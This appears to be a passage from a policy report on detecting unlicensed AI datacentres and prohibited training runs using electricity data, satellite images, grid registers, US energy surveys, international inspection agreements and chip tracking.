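Even a very accurate power meter wouldn't be enough to detect a prohibited training run inside a licensed datacentre. Ten thousand H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator can't account for 1% of them, 72,000 chip-hours a month are unexplained. A training run of 10²⁴ operations, the lowest proposed threshold for a ban, takes about 278,000 chip-hours at full speed. The unexplained 1% would be enough for a prohibited run in about four months, and would add less to the site's power use than a change in the weather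 does.

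## How could the channels be combined, and who would be allowed to look?

An investigator can use electricity data to decide where to look more closely, but the data can't prove that a building contains computers. In a hypothetical country with five unlicensed datacentres above 10 MW, checking satellite images and permits would cut a list of about 25 suspected sites to about six. A regulator could run such a search if the law let it demand customer data from utilities. A foreign state would need an agreement that gave it most of the same access.

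### A search in four stages

The investigator applies the cheap checks to everyone and saves the expensive ones for the sites that remain:

1. List the customers with a large, flat load.
2. Remove registered datacentres and mines, and businesses whose age, staff or output explains their load.
3. Check images and permits for the remaining addresses.
4. Inspect the sites that still look suspicious.

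In the earlier example, 20 false alarms and an average of 4.75 real sites remained after the second stage. Suppose the check of images and permits flags 90% of unlicensed datacentres and 10% of everything else:

real sites: 4.75 × 0.9 ≈ 4.3

false alarms: 20 × 0.1 = 2

Inspectors would visit about six places and find an unlicensed datacentre at two in three of them, instead of one in five. At the prices given earlier, sharp images of one square kilometre around each of the 25 addresses would cost between about $375 and several thousand dollars, though a seller might insist on a larger order.

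The extra check also loses some real sites. On average, the search now misses 0.7 of the five datacentres, compared with 0.25 before.

An investigator who worried more about missed sites could inspect every customer that either test flagged. Koopmanschap and Barten note that combining power data with images shortens the list of candidates, and that a site may look ordinary from above but still have an odd power draw. But one rule can't provide both advantages, as the table shows for the 2,000 large customers in the example.

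| Sites that inspectors visit | Real sites | False alarms | Chance that a visit finds a datacentre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by electricity data | 4.75 | 20 | 1 in 5 |
| Flagged by both electricity data and images | 4.3 | 2 | 2 in 3 |
| Flagged by either | 4.98 | 217 | 1 in 45 |
| Flagged by images | 4.5 | 200 | 1 in 45 |

### When both tests make the same mistake

These figures are based on the assumption that the two tests err independently, so that a business wrongly flagged by the electricity test is no more likely than any other to be wrongly flagged by the image check. Koopmanschap and Barten call the two channels independent, but their appendix lists hospitals, hotels and supermarkets as look-alikes for a 1 MW datacentre in both power use and cooling equipment. A business with a lot of refrigeration draws power day and night and needs large outdoor units to get rid of the heat.

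Suppose 15 of the 20 false alarms are hospitals and cold stores, and the image check wrongly flags 60% of those but only 10% of the other five. The number of false alarms left is then:

15 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.1 = 9.5

Inspectors would have to visit nearly 14 places, and fewer than a third would be unlicensed datacentres.

The overlap should be smaller at 10 MW, where many of the look-alikes are smelters and paper mills that don't resemble a datacentre from above. But both tests will wrongly flag a lawful datacentre almost every time if it is missing from the register. The earlier example assumed a register listing 95% of the 200 lawful datacentres and mines, which left out only ten. If the register listed 36%, the share of expected datacentres that reported under the European Union's energy rules, it would leave out 128, and the image check would flag about 115 of them.

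Both tests can also miss the same site. A datacentre in an old factory that uses the factory's grid connection may need neither a new building nor a new power line. If the images missed every site that the electricity data missed, visiting every site that either test flagged would find 95% of the datacentres, the same as the electricity test alone.

A check that responds to computers rather than cooling would avoid much of this overlap. Koopmanschap and Barten describe sensors placed near a building to pick up ground vibration, noise or the electromagnetic emissions of computing equipment. A cold store's compressors also vibrate, so electromagnetic emissions are probably the most useful for telling a datacentre from a cold store. Because the sensors have to be close to the building, they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching. Vibration sensors might also help with underground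 sites that cameras cannot see, unless the operator damps the machinery.

### What do connection records show?

Maksimov points out that a connection request gives a new site's peak demand but doesn't show how its load will behave. Many projects also change or disappear before they draw any power. Howland (2026) reports in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* that the US Department of Energy wants a way to track continuously whether each project enters service or is delayed, reduced or cancelled. The department is concerned with who pays for new power stations, but an investigator could use the same record to find a project that is listed as cancelled but is drawing power.

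American grid operators are building their own lists. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six of them to justify their rules for large loads or propose new ones. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) finds that the resulting proposals differ by region and don't form a national system.

PJM went further in July and proposed a register of large users, who could lose some of their supply during shortages (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). FERC has since approved a rule that makes utilities report customers of 50 MW or more for the register, according to a Taiwanese news report (商傳媒, 2026, *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管*). The reliability standards that NERC has sent to FERC also start at 50 MW and cover only sites supplied at 100 kV or more. A 50 MW site could run about 30,000 H100s with their cooling, three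 times the number that *A Narrow Path* would prohibit.

Texas has gathered more detail. On the governor's directive, its grid operator ERCOT sent more than 250 questions to over 400 datacentre projects, and 95% answered. This response rate is far higher than Europe's, probably in part because ERCOT already knew whom to ask. But by 3 December only six projects had agreed to let ERCOT publish their individual answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT thinks some operators don't want to reveal their exact location, so it will now ask for the county instead of coordinates. County-level data would be enough to study the state's water supply, but an investigator needs an address to rule a site out.

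### The American surveys

In 2024, owners of cryptocurrency mines went to court and got the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) to withdraw a compulsory survey. The agency has been more cautious with datacentres. EIA (2026) launched voluntary pilots in March, covering Texas, Washington state, and Northern Virginia with Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies there and asked each to report on at least one datacentre. The questions cover on-site generation, which a utility's meter can't record. In a letter of April 2026, EIA's administrator called the pilots a necessary step towards a compulsory national survey and promised a second round in at least three more states.

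On 27 November, EIA proposed a yearly survey of every American datacentre designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). EIA expects 1,400 responses, each taking nearly nine hours to prepare. It plans to start in 2027, but the notice doesn't say whether answering will be compulsory. The public can comment until 26 January.

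The expected number of responses is itself useful for estimating how many datacentres exist. If each response covers one site and, as Pilz and Heim thought, the United States has a third of the world's datacentres, there are about 4,200 above 1 MW worldwide. Pilz and Heim's own estimates only narrowed this number to between 335 and 30,000.

A licensing authority couldn't use the survey answers to find individual offenders, because EIA would publish only totals, under a law that keeps answers given for statistics confidential. If the authority had licensed 1,000 datacentres above 1 MW and EIA counted 1,400, the authority would know that about 400 were unlicensed but not which ones. An operator hiding a site would probably not fill in the form, so the total would also be too low.

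EIA could also ask the utilities. According to Aldern's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring*, their sales reports currently sort customers into residential, commercial, industrial and transport, so datacentres aren't counted separately. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act would require EIA to measure datacentres' electricity use. Aldern described it in November as still under consideration in the Senate, while 商傳媒 reported that Congress passed it on 1 December. Data from utilities wouldn't depend on the operator's willingness to answer, but a utility would still misclassify a datacentre that it believed was a cold store.

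### Would wider disclosure help?

Two other bills would make more of this information public. One, the Data Center Oversight Act, would require operators to disclose who owns a site and how much energy and water it uses, with fines of up to $1 million a day for missing or misleading reports (Edwards, 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use*). Knowing who owns each site would help an investigator connect sites that belong to the same operator.

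Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a bill that would require yearly public reports from AI datacentres above 50 MW. The bill would count a connected group of facilities as one, so an operator couldn't avoid reporting just by dividing a campus into smaller buildings. Ten separate 1 MW sites would still fall far below the threshold.

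Maksimov argues that reporting should be compulsory and that operators should report training and inference separately. An inspector could then check a site's declaration against its power readings. However, Maksimov also suggests that the EIA remove names and combine the figures before publishing them, because companies fear revealing trade secrets. Grid planners could use the combined figures, but an outside investigator couldn't use them to rule out lawful sites.

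### What could a utility, a regulator and a foreign state each do?

The table shows how far each observer could get through the four stages without help.

| Stage | Utility | Regulator | Foreign state |
|---|---|---|---|
| List large, flat loads | Can do this for its own customers | Can do this if the law lets it demand customer data | Needs the utility's help or stolen data |
| Remove explained loads | Knows connection dates, but may lack the licence register | Holds the register and can ask for tax and staff records | Needs the other government's records |
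| Check images and permits | Can do this, but has little reason to | Can do this and can ask other agencies for permits | Can buy or take satellite images, and read any permits that are public |
| Inspect | Can usually check the meter and wiring | Can enter if the law or a warrant allows it | Needs an invitation or an agreement |

A utility could produce the first list quickly from its billing system. But it would see only part of an operation that spread its sites across several utilities' areas, and it may not be free to share the list, as the Sacramento ruling showed.

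A foreign state would start with the images. Even if it could identify the same 2,000 large sites without electricity records, it would have about 200 false alarms and could not inspect any of them. The utility's data would reduce the number of false alarms to two.

In a recent American study, outsiders could identify very large datacentres but only estimate their electricity use. WVTF's *Study reveals just how much energy Virginia’s data centers use* (2026) reports that Harvard researchers listed 403 sites using satellite images and industry research. Based on the sites' power capacity, they estimated total use at 82 TWh a year, an average of 23 MW per site.

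In Virginia, the 142 datacentres on the list accounted for about 15% of the state's electricity sales. Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, can identify its customers without satellites, and has estimated that datacentres bought 28% of the electricity its Virginia business sold last year. The two percentages cover different territories and periods, so the gap doesn't measure how much the researchers missed. Still, Aldern thinks their total is probably an undercount, because they included only very large sites that they could verify.

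### What would an international agreement have to grant?

Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include monitoring power consumption. For a search like the one above, a foreign inspector would need the interval data of every large customer, with names and addresses, because data from declared datacentres alone wouldn't reveal an undeclared one.

The inspector would also need a way to check the data, since a government hiding a datacentre could delete the datacentre's account from the file. An agreement could let inspectors put sealed meters on the substations that supply large customers. They could then calculate an energy balance, as utilities do to detect theft. A deleted 10 MW account would leave a 10 MW gap at the substation. On-site generation would need separate rules, covering fuel records or meters on the generators.

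Inspectors must eventually be allowed inside suspected sites. Six of the eight proposals include challenge inspections, in which one party demands to see a site it suspects. Koopmanschap and Barten classify these as a check on sites already under control. To find hidden sites, inspectors would need the right to enter buildings that the host country says contain no AI chips. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI datacentres in sensitive military facilities, because that could make verification much harder.

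An agreement could also protect people who report violations, as five of the eight proposals would. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to work for many kinds of claim. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller sites employ fewer people who could speak up.

### Should inspectors track chips instead?

Counting equipment is already the usual way to estimate how much electricity American datacentres use. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) combined equipment shipment figures with models of the power each device and its cooling would use. Scher and Thiergart give three reasons for going much further and tracking individual AI chips.

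The main risk, described in the previous section, is that a government trains a model across several sites too small to find by their power use. More efficient chips would make those sites even harder to find. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 each year. At that rate, a site with the same computing capacity as their 8 MW example would need only about 1.3 MW after four years.

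Training methods are also improving. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If both trends continued, the power needed would fall by a factor of 4.8 each year, and matching a training run that needs 10 MW today would take about 0.4 MW in two years. Chip tracking would also become harder, because a violation would require fewer chips.

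Their next reason is that an AI agreement is about AI chips, and most datacentres have few or none. They cite a 2024 estimate that non-AI computing used over 80% of datacentre power. That share has probably fallen since, but inspectors who started from a list of all datacentres would still spend much of their time on ordinary servers.

Finally, they argue that the supply chain is narrow enough to watch, because fewer than 20 factories make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten agree, noting that only three companies make the fast memory the chips need, and that one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits.

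Chip tracking could start with inspectors who count the chips in each declared datacentre and install cameras to check that they stay there. Later, the chips could report their own location. A chip would exchange signals with servers around the world, and the response times would show roughly where it was. Each chip would need a secret digital key to prove its identity, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Scher and Thiergart estimate that designing more secure chips and replacing enough of the old ones would take two to five years.

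They write that international agreements would probably benefit from monitoring both chips and datacentre construction, but that domestic regulators, who face less determined opponents, may manage by monitoring datacentres alone. Their criticism of searching for sites therefore applies least to licensing laws like the one Singapore has passed.

### Finding the chips that were sold before tracking began

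Chip tracking can't by itself locate chips that companies sold before the tracking began. Scher and Thiergart would rely on governments to declare these chips and on inspectors to count them, so the weak point is chips that nobody declares. They urge governments to begin recording sales and resales now.

The gap in tracing chips to owners could be large. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten split the other 4.5 million into about 1.1 million attributed to China and 3.4 million held by a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. They think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If those were all H100s, they would draw about 1.7 GW with cooling and could fill 100 sites of the size that *A Narrow Path* would prohibit.

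The count goes out of date as factories ship more chips, and Epoch AI has since located a much larger share of the world's AI computing. But the most recent chips are the easiest to trace, because the biggest companies buy most of them and announce where they are building. Older chips that have been resold may remain unaccounted for.

Inspectors could use chip records and electricity records together. Suppose sales records show that companies in a country bought 500,000 H100s, and its government declares 480,000. Inspectors would then know that 20,000 chips were missing, enough to add about 33 MW to the load somewhere. They couldn't learn from electricity data alone that any chips were missing. The sales records would have to be accurate, because a 5% error would be 25,000 chips, more than the number missing. The government could also claim that the missing chips had broken, so it would need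 to keep the broken ones for inspectors to count.

If every new chip went straight to a monitored site, this search would be needed only once, when the agreement began. Without secure tracking, it would have to continue indefinitely, because new chips could keep reaching hidden sites.

### How much could stay hidden?

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: controlling what monitored chips do, keeping new chips within the monitored group, and finding hidden ones. They conclude that finding hidden chips is the first task to become impossible as the permitted amount of computing falls. The other two tasks start from chips inspectors already know about. They write that if hidden sites can't be found, the system "monitors only the compute that actors choose to show".

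They think unconcealed sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable, but that detection gets much harder below that size, even without concealment. They can't rule out concealed sites of up to 100,000, though they think one that large would be difficult to hide. Their estimate of a million missing chips sets only a very loose upper limit.

The figure of 10,000 is based on a single analysis, Clymer's classifier for satellite images, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than the published ones.

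The classifier's results also depend on a site's power, not on how much computing it does. It worked reliably only down to 10 MW, which is enough to run and cool about 6,000 H100s. If the projection for Google's newest Omaha building holds, 10 MW will supply about 38,000 H100-equivalents in 2028. The smallest reliably detectable size would then rise well above 10,000 H100-equivalents unless the classifier improved or chip tracking kept the newer chips out of hidden sites.

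Koopmanschap and Barten also left several questions out of their analysis. They studied only AI accelerators, so their estimates don't cover an operator who pools gaming chips. They didn't assess legal, commercial or sovereignty objections, any of which could stop a technically feasible search. They also didn't work out how countries such as the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.
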